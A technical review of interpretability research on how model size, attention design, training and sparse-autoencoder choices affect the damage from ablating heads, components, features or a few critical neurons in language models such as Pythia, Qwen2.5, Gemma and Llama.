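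Venkatesh made this comparison on three tasks. The indirect-object task is the earlier one with Mary and John, and its score is the model's margin in favour of the right name. In the repeated-sequence task, the model reads random tokens in which B follows A, and must predict B when A appears again. Two heads typically do this together. One gives each position a record of the token before it. The other, called an induction head, finds the position where that record is A and copies the token there, which is B. In the fact task, the model completes sentences such as "The capital of France is".

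### Head counts in Pythia

The table shows how many heads Venkatesh had to remove from each of three Pythia models to cut its performance by 80%, taking the most damaging heads first. The last column uses only the 84 facts that all three models get right.

| Model | Heads in total | Indirect object | Repeated sequence | Shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 144 | 5 | – | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | 2 | 22 | 50 |
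| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 93 |

The smallest model did worse than random guessing on repeated sequences, so it has no count for that task. The other counts show no steady trend with size, but they fall as a share of all heads on every task, from 3.5% to 0.3% for indirect objects, from 5.7% to 2.7% for repeated sequences, and from 94% to 9% for facts.

The largest model has seven times as many heads as the smallest. The extra heads would help protect the indirect-object task if heads were removed at random, but they do little against targeted removal. Removing ten heads at random would miss all three of the largest model's important heads about 97% of the time, and all five of the smallest model's about 70% of the time.

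Venkatesh also tested each model on all the facts it knew (91, 265 and 357). The counts then fell steadily with size, from 135 heads to 36 to 4. This would make the largest model by far the most fragile, but the result is hard to reconcile with the one for shared facts. Removing the heads in layer 16 of the largest model reportedly reduced its accuracy on the 357 facts to zero, yet removing any single layer lowered accuracy on the shared facts by at most 30%. The shared facts are a subset of the 357, so the results cannot both be right if Venkatesh scored the two sets in the same way.

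### Heads that share keys and values

To bring in information from elsewhere in the text, an attention head compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key from each position it can see. The better the match, the more of that position's value the head copies. For head i, the calculation is

output = softmax(Q_i K_iᵀ / √d) V_i

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values at each position, and d is the number of dimensions in a query. Softmax turns the matches into weights that add up to 1. In Pythia, every head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory when the model runs. Each layer of Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads and 4 key-value heads, so seven query heads share each set.

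The Qwen2.5 models required removing far fewer heads. According to Venkatesh's tables, removing one head was enough for the indirect-object and fact tasks at all three model sizes, while the repeated-sequence task required removing 2, 6 and 6 heads as size increased. In the indirect-object task, removing the top head made the two smaller models favour the wrong name and reduced the largest model's margin by 90%. Venkatesh concludes that attention-head design predicts concentration better than model size does.

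The two families' counts may not measure the same thing, though, because Venkatesh describes a removal in Qwen2.5 as disrupting every query head that shares the removed keys and values. If so, six removals from the 7-billion-parameter model could disable up to 42 query heads, more than the 28 heads removed from the largest Pythia model on the same task.

The heads whose removal does the most damage may also matter outside the task. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, these heads were in the first layer for both indirect objects and facts. Removing a first-layer head changes the input to every later layer, so it could disrupt the model's processing of any text. As a control in the indirect-object task, Venkatesh removed a random head from the middle of the network, and this did no damage. This shows that the model can lose some heads safely, but not that the first-layer head is specific to the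 task. A better control would measure how well the model predicts ordinary text without that first-layer head.

The reported results are inconsistent here too. For facts in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the table gives one removal, but the text gives eight and describes a sudden change between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. If the table is right, the number of removals is the same at both sizes, although the most damaging head moves from layer 4 to layer 0, the first layer. The text also attributes a 97% loss of accuracy in the 1.5-billion-parameter model to removing one key-value head, while a table caption attributes it to removing every head in the first layer.

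Venkatesh's study is a single-author preprint, and it compares model families that differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe as well as attention. The prompts about facts also differed, with sentences to complete for Pythia and questions for Qwen2.5. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require training matched models with and without it.

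### Counting smaller parts

A head is a large unit, and in GPT-2 small each one outputs 64 numbers, which may serve different purposes. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, treated each of these numbers and each ordinary neuron as a separate component. A component's direct contribution to a token's score is proportional to its activation and to how far its outgoing weights point in that token's direction. Oskin ranked the components by contribution and counted how many it took to reach 90% of the net total of all contributions.

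The answer depends heavily on how we treat contributions that cancel. Suppose three components contribute 6, 3 and 1, another 100 contribute 0.5 each, and 100 more contribute −0.5 each. The net is 10, and the two largest contributions add up to 90% of it. If we ignore the signs, the total is 110, and reaching 90% takes 181 components. In a model that Oskin trained using GPT-2 small's design, the median number of components needed was 53 out of 46,080 when using the net, and 23,971 when using absolute values. The lower figure measures how few components could supply the total, not how many affect it.

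The table shows two families in which Oskin tested several sizes. The last column gives the median number of top-ranked components whose removal changed the predicted token. Across twelve models trained by other groups, this median ranged from 31 to 330.

| Model | Components for 90% of the net | Share of all components | Removals to change the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 71 | 0.05% | 8 |
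| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 132 | 0.04% | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 191 | 0.03% | 9 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 101 | 0.06% | 7 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 162 | 0.05% | 14 |

Within each family, larger models spread a prediction over more components, but that number grew more slowly than the model did. The wider spread did not reliably protect predictions when components were removed. The largest Qwen2.5 model needed 2.7 times as many components as the smallest to reach 90% of the net, but removing nine of them was typically enough to change its answer. Removing equally small random sets rarely changed a prediction in any model.

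These figures cover only predictions that the model gave a probability of at least 0.3. More confident predictions depended on fewer components, so differences in confidence between models could affect the comparison. The last column also leaves out between 0% and 11% of each model's predictions, because removing top-ranked components never changed them. Changing a prediction is easier than causing Venkatesh's 80% damage, since the right token only has to fall behind one other token.

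In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, Oskin found that 87% of the components that supplied 90% of the net were in the last quarter of the layers, while Venkatesh's most damaging heads were in the first layer. Both results can be right, because Oskin's ranking counts only what a component adds directly to the output. A first-layer head can contribute little directly and still be essential to the later layers that use its output, as we would expect if it does general processing.

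Oskin also looked for the smallest set of components that could produce the predicted token with every other component at that position set to zero. The median was between 2 and 16 in the twelve outside models, and it was 2 in both of the 7-billion-parameter models. Setting the other components to zero also removes everything that favours competing tokens, so a small contribution can be enough to produce the predicted token. The median of 2 therefore doesn't show that these large models use only two components for a prediction. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the search succeeded on only 32 of 60 predictions.

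The same test gives some evidence of redundancy. In Oskin's own model, searches from two different starting points often found different sets, and about a fifth of the pairs had no component in common. More than one set could therefore produce the same answer when no other components competed with it. Yet removing top-ranked components from the intact model changed 73% of its predictions, and in those cases it took a median of 13 removals. So even if several sets can each produce an answer alone, the full model may not keep that answer after losing one of them.

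### Self-repair

Removing a head can do less damage than the head's normal contribution would suggest, because later parts of the network may compensate for the loss. McGrath and colleagues named this form of self-repair the Hydra effect. The eight backup heads in GPT-2 small's indirect-object task are an example.

A network can have spare copies of a head without self-repair. Suppose two copies each add 4 to a margin of 10. If removing one lowers the margin to 6, the other copy still contributes 4 and no self-repair has occurred. If the margin falls only to 8, other parts of the network must have raised their contributions by a total of 2. Researchers detect self-repair by comparing the drop in the margin with the contribution they removed.

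Oskin made this comparison in the model with GPT-2 small's design. Removing the top 4, 16 or 64 components lowered the predicted token's score by only about half of their total contribution (42%, 50% and 47%, respectively). Oskin attributes this to the remaining components computing something different after the removal, as McGrath and colleagues and then Rushing and Nanda (2024) had reported.

This can also happen without a backup switching on. Oskin describes work by Janiak and colleagues on a four-layer transformer in which later components removed about 90% of one head's output. Suppose such a head adds 10 to a score and later components subtract 9. If the head is removed, the later components have nothing to subtract, so the score falls by only 1. The network appears to have repaired nine tenths of the damage, although no other part has taken over the head's job.

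Normalization can have a similar effect. Before producing its output, a transformer divides the main vector by a measure of its size. Suppose the right token has a score of 10 and its closest competitor has 6. Removing a component lowers the right token's score by 2 and also shrinks the vector by 20%. Dividing by the smaller size then raises the two scores from 8 and 6 to 10 and 7.5. The right token's score is back to 10, but its margin has fallen from 4 to 2.5.

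Oskin therefore prefers the margin as a measure of damage. In Oskin's model, the score and the margin rarely differed on whether a removal helped or hurt, but in the original GPT-2 they differed in up to 45% of cases. The estimate that about half the loss disappears comes from raw scores in one small model, so we can't use it to judge whether self-repair becomes stronger as models grow.

### Supervising every layer

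Training can change how much damage a removal does, even when the size and design stay the same. In Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, two small transformers had identical designs, with six layers and six heads per layer. Ordinary training scores only the prediction from the last layer. Kerce trained one model that way and also scored the other model's predictions from every earlier layer:

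total loss = final loss + 0.1 × Σ_ℓ [(ℓ + 1)/6 × loss at layer ℓ]

The sum runs over layers 0 to 4, so later layers count for more. The extra terms reward each layer for making progress towards the answer without relying on later layers. With this per-layer supervision, 26% of the model's predictions settled in the first two layers, compared with 5% in the control.

Kerce then set the outputs of two heads in the last layer to zero and measured the change in the probability of the right answer.

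| Task | Test cases | Change with per-layer supervision | Change in the control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping capital letters | 8 | −11.4% | −2.1% | 5.4 |
| Matching a pronoun's gender | 16 | −2.0% | −0.3% | 6.7 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 50 | +1.15% | +0.05% | 23 |

The effects were 5 to 23 times larger with per-layer supervision. But the largest ratio comes from a task where removing the heads slightly helped on average, so it is not evidence that the model depended on them. The changes in the supervised model had a standard deviation of 6.32%. If that is the spread across the 50 cases, the average change of 1.15% has a standard error of about 0.9%, and the true average could easily be zero. The difference in spread is more informative. The control's standard deviation was only 0.63%, so removing the heads changed individual answers much more in the supervised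 model, in both directions.

Kerce attributes the control's small effects to the Hydra effect, but the two heads may have contributed little in the first place. Kerce reports results for the same pair of heads in both models, but those heads need not do the same job in separately trained networks. Both models also kept information about each token's identity in a separate, fixed part of the main vector, so the control was not a standard transformer. The experiment shows that training affected the damage from removing these heads, but it does not measure how much of the difference came from self-repair.

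### How the kind of ablation changes the result

When researchers remove most of a model at once, the result can depend almost entirely on the values they substitute for the missing parts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied copying in five Pythia models. The models read five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and had to give the target. An automated search looked for a circuit, meaning a small set of connections between heads and blocks of neurons that could do the task while all the other connections carried substitute values. This tests whether a few connections are enough for the task, not whether the model can do it without them.

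To obtain the substitute values, the researchers replaced the five repeated words with random ones, left the rest of the text unchanged, and ran the model on this version. The table gives average results for circuits found this way, with connection counts calculated from the reported shares.

| Model | Main vector | Layers × heads per layer | Connections in the circuit | Share of all connections | Accuracy |
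|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 512 | 6 × 8 | about 410 | 31% | 42% |
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 12 × 12 | about 1,410 | 12% | 92% |
| Pythia 410M | 1,024 | 24 × 16 | about 3,550 | 4.4% | 96% |
| Pythia 1B | 2,048 | 16 × 8 | about 910 | 9.1% | 93% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 24 × 16 | about 2,260 | 2.8% | 88% |

The smallest model's low score mostly reflects the difficulty of the task, since even the intact model was right only 30–67% of the time. In the other models, a small share of the connections was enough for high accuracy. But with zeros as the substitute values, the circuits in the three largest models were right at most 0.5% of the time. The smaller models' circuits were more accurate, at 13–61% for the model with 70 million parameters and 2–25% for the one with 160 million, depending on how common the words were.

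The results with zeros are more likely due to unusual activations than to copying depending on many more connections in larger models. The larger models' circuits leave out 91–97% of all connections, and setting that many to zero produces activations unlike any that occurred in training. Using average values instead gave accuracies between 14% and 68%.

The number of connections doesn't rise steadily with size either. The two largest models have main vectors of the same dimension, but the circuit in the 1.4-billion-parameter model has more than twice as many connections. That model has three times as many heads, so the search had many more candidate connections. The counts are rough because the researchers chose a pruning threshold separately for each model, and moving to the next threshold could change a circuit's size two- or threefold.

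Counting heads can also lead to a different conclusion than counting connections. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 12% when the researchers kept only the connections that appeared in the circuits for every range of word frequency. Accuracy rose to 97% when they also kept all the other outgoing connections from the same heads and blocks. So a small set of heads can look sufficient because keeping each head also keeps many additional connections.

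There was some sign that larger models have more alternative routes. The circuits found by three searches on different samples of similar words shared 68–73% of their connections in the smallest model but only 21–27% in the largest. Circuits from different searches were almost equally accurate on each other's test data. Bayat Makou and colleagues caution that the differences could come from the search method, and that only removing several circuits together would show whether the model has alternatives.

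If those alternatives exist, they cannot fully replace the circuits. When the researchers replaced the connections in a circuit and left the others intact, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.44% for the other six. In the largest model, disrupting about 3% of the connections eliminated copying.

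## What happens when sparse-autoencoder features are removed from models of different sizes?

Researchers can remove features that a sparse autoencoder has estimated from a language model's main vector, instead of removing heads or neurons. If larger models hold more spare copies of their features, removing a feature should damage them less.

### Removing one feature

Let x be the model's activation vector at some layer. The autoencoder computes

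f_i = ReLU(w_i · (x − b) + c_i)

x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i d_i

The first line is the encoder, which computes how active feature i is. The second is the decoder, which rebuilds the vector by adding up the features' directions d_i, each multiplied by that feature's activity. Training adjusts w_i, d_i, b and c_i to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small while keeping few features active. One way to keep few active is to add a penalty proportional to Σ f_i. A TopK autoencoder instead keeps the k largest activities and sets the rest to zero.

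The rebuilt vector never matches the original exactly, so there is a reconstruction error e = x − x̂. To remove feature j, researchers encode x, set f_j to zero, decode, and add the error back:

x′ = (x̂ − f_j d_j) + e = x − f_j d_j

The rest of the model then runs on x′. All the other features cancel out of the formula, so the procedure subtracts only the removed feature's estimated contribution from the original vector and leaves in place whatever the dictionary doesn't reconstruct.

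Some researchers leave out the reconstruction error and compare a model running on x̂ − f_j d_j with one running on x̂, so that only feature j differs between the two runs. This can make a feature look more essential than it is. Suppose an answer needs evidence of at least 6, feature j supplies 7, and the model has a copy of the feature, also worth 7, that the autoencoder missed. With the error added back, removing feature j leaves 7, and the model still gives the answer. Without the error, the copy is missing from both runs, so removing feature j leaves 0 and the model no longer gives the answer.

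### How the dictionary can imitate redundancy

A large dictionary may represent one direction in the model with several features. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe one form of this, feature sharding, in which features with nearly the same direction are active on different inputs. In an autoencoder with about 65,000 features for Pythia 160M, one feature responded to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". Their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, but the features were active 316 and 57 times and only 7 times together. When they added each direction to the model where neither feature was active, the two changed the model's output scores in almost the same way (cosine similarity 0.94).

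Sharding makes the damage from removing a single feature look small. Suppose a model has one direction for colour, and losing it reduces performance by 1 unit on each of 1,000 inputs. If the dictionary has one colour feature, removing it does 1,000 units of damage. If the dictionary has ten shards, each active on a different 100 inputs, removing one does only 100 units of damage, although the model is the same and has no spare. Removing all ten together would show that there is no spare, because the damage would be 1,000 units, equal to the sum of the individual damages, and the joint-damage ratio would be 1.

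Across more than 600 autoencoders, Zhang and Wang found that near-duplicate directions were most common among the features that contributed most to total activity. In the median autoencoder, the top quarter of features by activity had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average feature. Sharding may therefore affect the features researchers are most likely to remove.

A dictionary can also put part of a general feature into more specific ones. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of a feature for cities in the USA that stays inactive for New York and Detroit, where features for those cities activate instead. This problem, called absorption, gets worse as the dictionary grows. Removing the general feature would not affect how the model handles New York, which could be mistaken for evidence of a backup feature.

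Small dictionaries have the opposite problem, called hedging. If an autoencoder has no room for two correlated features, it reduces its error by mixing some of one into the other. Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder with a single feature on data that had two true features at right angles, where the second could occur only alongside the first. The learned direction was roughly (0.97, 0.24), so it contained about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first. When both true features have strength 1, the learned feature's activity is 0.97 + 0.24 = 1.21, ignoring biases. Removing it subtracts (1.17, 0.29), which includes 29% of the second feature. The damage from changing both features is then attributed to one, so it looks more concentrated than it is.

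Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, using dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 features. Hedging fell steeply as the dictionary grew but never reached zero. Comparing models with the same dictionary size may therefore not be fair, because a larger model may have more features to fit into the dictionary. Scaling the dictionary with the width of the main vector is a reasonable alternative, but nobody knows whether the number of features grows at that rate.

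### Damage in nine models

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same method to train TopK autoencoders on the middle layer of nine models and test them, with 64 active features per token and a dictionary four times the dimension of the main vector. The training and test text came from Wikipedia. They removed one feature at a time, without adding the reconstruction error back, and measured damage as the increase in the model's average loss per prediction, in nats. An increase of 0.01 nats means the model gives the right token about 1% less probability on average.

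The table shows the total damage from removing each of the 50 most important features separately. The last column excludes features that partly follow one dominant direction, for reasons explained below. Its totals are the reported average for the top 50 remaining features, multiplied by 50.

| Model | Main vector | Summed damage, all features | Summed damage, dominant direction excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
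| Pythia 70M | 512 | 1.86 | 1.24 |
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 3.38 | 0.92 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2.68 | 0.32 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 1.99 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3,584 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 4.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 5.50 | 0.91 |

The figures for all features show no simple trend with size. In Pythia, the damage rises from the smallest model to the next and then falls, and in Gemma it rises slightly. Differences between model families are much larger. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are similar in size, but the summed damage is almost seven times as high in Qwen.

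Much of this damage comes from how the autoencoder represents one direction. Language models produce a few extremely large activations, so in these models 70–99.9% of the variation in the middle layer lies along a single direction. A TopK autoencoder can rebuild that direction with one feature or with several features tilted away from it. For example, two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with an activity of 83.3, add up to the activation (100, 0) because their sideways parts cancel. Removing the first leaves (50, −66.7), which has a large sideways part that was absent from the original activation.

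Delisle and Tan tested this by removing only the sideways part of each top feature. This reproduced 88–100% of the average damage in the four models for which they highlight the result. The tilted features also changed between training runs. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match when the researchers retrained the autoencoder from a different random start. We can learn little about which features the model depends on from a feature that appears in only one run.

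The two-feature example also shows why joint removal can do a different kind of damage. Removing both features leaves (0, 0), which has no sideways signal but also nothing along the main direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the top 50 features together increased the loss by 5.65 nats, close to the sum of the separate effects. Most of the damage in the separate removals came from the sideways parts. In the joint removal, taking out only the parts along the dominant direction increased the loss by 4.43 nats, compared with 1.98 for only the sideways parts. A joint-damage ratio close to 1 therefore doesn't mean that the 50 features contribute independently.

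With the tilted features excluded, damage now falls steadily with size in Pythia, from 1.24 to 0.25, but still rises from the smaller Gemma model to the larger one. The redundancy claim predicts the Pythia trend, but there are other explanations. The top 50 features are 2.4% of the smallest model's dictionary and 0.3% of the largest's, so the larger dictionary may divide the same information more finely. The largest model also has 15 layers after the point of removal, compared with two in the smallest, which gives it more opportunity for self-repair. Width, depth and dictionary size increase together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

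An informal comparison, *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, also shows no clear effect of model size. On mathematical tasks, removing a single feature changed the output in 4 of 12 conditions in GPT-2 small and 2 of 12 in Gemma 2 9B. On other tasks, the counts were 3 of 32 and 4 of 32, respectively.

### The autoencoder can matter more than model size

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched 3.9 million features from six models for those that respond to a single word and its variants, because the purpose of such features is easy to check. Removing one should lower the model's score for that word, and the score fell significantly in 178 of the 208 layers tested across combinations of models and autoencoders.

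Single-word features were rarer in the larger of two Gemma models. They made up 0.47% of one layer's dictionary in Gemma-2-2B and 0.14% in Gemma-2-9B, a drop by a factor of about 3.4. Both figures come from GemmaScope, a collection of autoencoders trained in a similar way. But these features were 46 times as common in Gemma-2-9B with GemmaScope as in Llama-3.1-8B with a different collection, LlamaScope. The autoencoders may not explain the whole gap, because the models, their tokenizers and their training data also differ. Part of the gap also comes from the search method, because a conversion step in LlamaScope alters the activities that the method relies on.

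For the removals, Cho and colleagues therefore found features by comparing their directions with the model's vectors for individual words. LlamaScope features looked redundant, because the word returned to within twice its original rank 96–98% of the time after a removal. GemmaScope features and those from a third group of autoencoders were harder to replace. Cho and colleagues report that this difference between autoencoder families holds on the same base model and is larger than the effect of scale within a family. They also found that changing only the autoencoder's activation function reversed the difference, which leaves the rest of the training recipe as a possible cause.

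The recovery test is lenient because a word that falls from first place to second counts as recovered, even though the model's prediction has changed. In LlamaScope, 88% of the removals still lowered the word's score, so the features affected the output, but usually not enough to move the word far down the ranking.

### Removing several features together

A small set of features can be essential to a task even in a model with billions of parameters. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, studied Gemma-2-2B on tasks whose rules appear in the prompt. In one task, the prompt assigns labels to pairs of words; the label for "produce" and "smell" might be "find". The model then reads a list containing one of the pairs among unrelated words and must give the pair's label.

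Nine features from a TopK autoencoder were active on at least 90% of the examples and consistently active across different versions of the task. The test used only examples that the intact model got right, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing all nine features at the last position of the prompt, with the reconstruction error added back, cut accuracy to 18.4%. Removing random sets of nine features that were active about as often and as strongly left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

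The table gives the results for three types of autoencoder, all with about 65,000 features and applied to the same layer. Matryoshka autoencoders train smaller dictionaries nested inside a larger one.

| Task | ReLU: features removed, accuracy | TopK: features removed, accuracy | Matryoshka: features removed, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying from a repeated sequence | 5, 95.7% | 5, 65.1% | 4, 64.3% |
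| Labelling word pairs | 25, 76.5% | 9, 18.4% | 14, 19.9% |
| Applying rules about invented categories | 78, 71.3% | 22, 47.1% | 20, 17.9% |
| Translating words | 27, 89.9% | 14, 72.9% | 16, 66.0% |

Removing 25 ReLU autoencoder features hurt performance on the labelling task far less than removing nine TopK features, even though the model, layer and task were the same. A researcher using only the ReLU autoencoder could therefore have concluded that the model tolerates losing features much better than the TopK result suggests.

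The nine features may not be specific to the labelling task. Their reported overlap with the five copying features implies that the two sets share four, so some of the nine probably support a more general ability to follow patterns in a prompt. Hoang and colleagues also caution that some features in a set may be unnecessary. They tested one model, so the result shows that a behaviour can depend on a few estimated features, but not how this dependence changes with model size.

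*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million cells. It reported the joint-damage ratios of 0.74 for pairs of features and 0.59 for triplets. The ratio for pairs comes from 20 pairs in a companion study, and the ratio for triplets comes from seven triplets. The "exhaustive" mapping in the title was a separate part of the work, which traced the effects of 4,065 features one at a time.

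Ordinary overlap between features' effects can explain the lower ratio for triplets, so it doesn't show that redundancy deepens as more features are removed. If each feature does 1 unit of damage alone and each pair does 1.48, the ratio for pairs is 0.74 and the effects of any two features overlap by 0.52. If damage works like the area covered by overlapping shapes, the ratio for all three must then lie between about 0.49 and 0.65, a range that includes the observed 0.59.

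The low ratios could also arise without spares if earlier features feed into later ones, because each triplet had one feature from layer 0, one from layer 5 and one from layer 11. A triplet that mixed two pathways had a ratio of 0.56, so the overlap may not reflect shared biological information. The experiment measured damage as a change in features at layer 17 and did not test whether Geneformer could still perform a task.

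The one-at-a-time tracing found signs of concentration in the same model. The median feature had significant effects on 284 later features, while 72 features each affected more than 1,000. The paper suggests that Geneformer may be fragile to the loss of these hubs and robust to the loss of other features, but it did not test this by removing the hubs together.

### Training a model to rely on one copy

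Training can reduce redundancy without changing the width. In *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, Ye and Cui (2026) reserved 16 of the 3,072 dimensions of the main vector in Phi-3-Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, for five topics: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. They first wrote the correct values into these dimensions so that the model could learn to use them. They then stopped and trained the model to produce the values itself, with an extra loss for errors.

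After retraining, the topics were harder to detect from the unreserved dimensions. Ye and Cui trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect each topic at layer 10. Average accuracy was 82.3% using all the original model's dimensions and 71.9% using the retrained model's 3,056 unreserved dimensions. The largest drop was for cats, from 77.8% to 59.7%. Accuracy for finance, which had no reserved dimensions, fell only from 87.0% to 85.4%, so general changes during retraining probably don't explain the result.

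The model also came to depend on the reserved dimensions. When Ye and Cui forced the value for animals on and the value for dogs off, the model answered a request for a funny story with one about an owl and a squirrel. The information that remained outside the reserved dimensions was not enough to make the model write about dogs. However, this evidence comes from example texts, and Ye and Cui did not report how often such interventions succeed.

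Ye and Cui argue that keeping a second copy wastes dimensions the model could use for something else. If so, a wider model should be under less pressure to discard its spares, but they tested only one width. Alternatively, the copy may have faded because the first stage of training supplied perfect topic labels at every layer, which left the model less need to compute them itself. The copy did not disappear entirely, since the probes could still detect the topics to some extent. Reserving 16 dimensions raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 11.04 to 11.16, and reserving 128 raised it to 12.22.

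### How many directions affect the output?

Another approach is to estimate how many directions in a layer influence the model's output at all. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, define this number using the Jacobian J, a matrix that describes how each output score responds to a tiny change in each dimension of the main vector:

Σ = average of JᵀJ over many inputs

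causal dimension = exp(−Σ_i p_i ln p_i)

Here p_i is the share of the total effect along the i-th principal direction of the matrix Σ. Four directions with equal effects give a causal dimension of 4. If one direction accounts for 97% of the effect and the other three for 1% each, the causal dimension is about 1.2.

For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Sarkar and Deka estimate a causal dimension of about 1,990, out of a maximum of 2,304. They counted the autoencoder features whose estimated effect exceeded a fixed threshold, because calculating the dimension from the Jacobian would have taken too much computation. The count rose from 328 to 1,427 as the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 1,048,576 features, and they extrapolated the curve to an infinitely large dictionary.

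The extrapolation assumes that a large enough dictionary covers every direction that affects the output, that the estimated effects rank features correctly, and that every feature is sometimes active. Even if these assumptions hold, the count approaches the causal dimension only if the directions have roughly equal effects, and Sarkar and Deka's measurements suggest that they don't. Sarkar and Deka fitted the curve to only four points, and the 95% interval runs from 545 to 5,130, with an upper end more than twice the maximum possible value.

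The estimate also provides little evidence about the effects of removing features. Sarkar and Deka used a quick approximation to each feature's effect, and its correlation with the damage from setting features to zero was only 0.36. A large causal dimension doesn't establish redundancy either. If a model averages two copies of a signal, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the average unchanged, so the pair counts as one direction. Many influential directions may therefore mean that a layer holds many different signals with no spares.

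Sarkar and Deka set a separate threshold for each model to select the top 2% of 16,384 features, so they were bound to get about the same count, 328, for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Applying the larger model's threshold to the smaller one gave 336, so the estimated effects do have similar distributions. But they tested only one dictionary size for the larger model, which is not enough to estimate its causal dimension or to show that this dimension stays the same as models grow.

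## Why can removing a few neurons still wreck a very wide model?

A wide model can depend on a few neurons even if most others are expendable. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for critical neurons, a very small set whose joint removal destroys a language model's general abilities. They report finding such sets in all 21 models they tested, which had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. In two of the largest, setting three neurons to zero was enough.

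### Finding the critical set

The researchers measured damage with perplexity:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gives the right token at each position. If p is always 1/10, the perplexity is 10. The search stopped when perplexity had risen at least tenfold, so the typical probability of the right token had fallen to a tenth of its starting value or less.

There are too many possible sets of neurons to test them all, so Qin and colleagues first ranked the neurons by how much their activations changed, on average, when they added random noise to the input. They measured this over 100 noisy runs of a 30-token passage. They then zeroed the top neuron, the top two, the top three and so on, until perplexity crossed the threshold. The table gives results for some of the models. DeepSeek trained the distilled models on the output of a larger model.

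| Model | Main vector | Critical neurons | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 2,048 | 4 | 17.7 | 1.6 million |
| Llama 3B | 3,072 | 4 | 13.4 | 380,000 |
| Llama 8B | 4,096 | 5 | 10.9 | 1.5 million |
| Llama 70B | 8,192 | 7 | 5.4 | 3.9 million |
| Gemma 2B | 2,048 | 9 | 12.6 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Gemma 7B | 3,072 | 3 | 10.0 | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1,536 | 23 | 61 | 1,280 |
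| Distilled Qwen 32B | 5,120 | 28 | 9.4 | 807 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5,120 | 4 | 7.7 | 2,390 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5,120 | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8,192 | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |

A Llama model that gave equal probability to each of its roughly 128,000 tokens would have a perplexity of about 128,000. The damaged Llama models in the table have higher perplexities than that, so they are giving high probability to wrong tokens. The 70-billion-parameter model answered every question with a string of backslashes.

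Width doesn't predict the size of the critical set. The Llama counts rise slightly as the main vector widens, while the Gemma counts fall. Two Qwen2.5 models with main vectors of the same dimension collapse after 4 and 45 removals. The second collapse is much weaker, since removing the 45 neurons barely pushes perplexity past the tenfold threshold, and even 1,000 removals did not raise it a hundredfold. The larger sets may include neurons that don't matter, because the search removes neurons in ranked order. If the essential neurons were those ranked 1, 2 and 23, the search would report a set of 23.

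Random removals had much less effect. In the three largest models, removing up to 1,000 random neurons raised perplexity only gradually. The averaging argument does not hold here because a few neurons contribute far more than the rest.

Qin and colleagues overcount the neurons in the 72-billion-parameter model. They report over 1.1 billion, but its 80 layers have 29,568 hidden neurons each, or about 2.4 million in total. For both this model and the smallest Llama, their reported rates imply totals about 480 times the number of hidden neurons. They may have counted activations at several points in each layer and again at every token, but they don't explain the figure.

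Most of the critical neurons are outputs of the down-projection, the matrix that converts a block's hidden activations into a vector that is added to the main vector. The largest model has 8,192 such outputs per layer, or about 655,000 in total. Three of them are about one in 220,000, a tiny share but much larger than one in hundreds of millions.

### Collapse only when the whole set is gone

For two models, Qin and colleagues tested removing every combination of the four critical neurons. The table gives the range of perplexities for each number of neurons removed.

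| Critical neurons removed | Llama 1B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| One | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| Four | 1.59 million | 387,000 |

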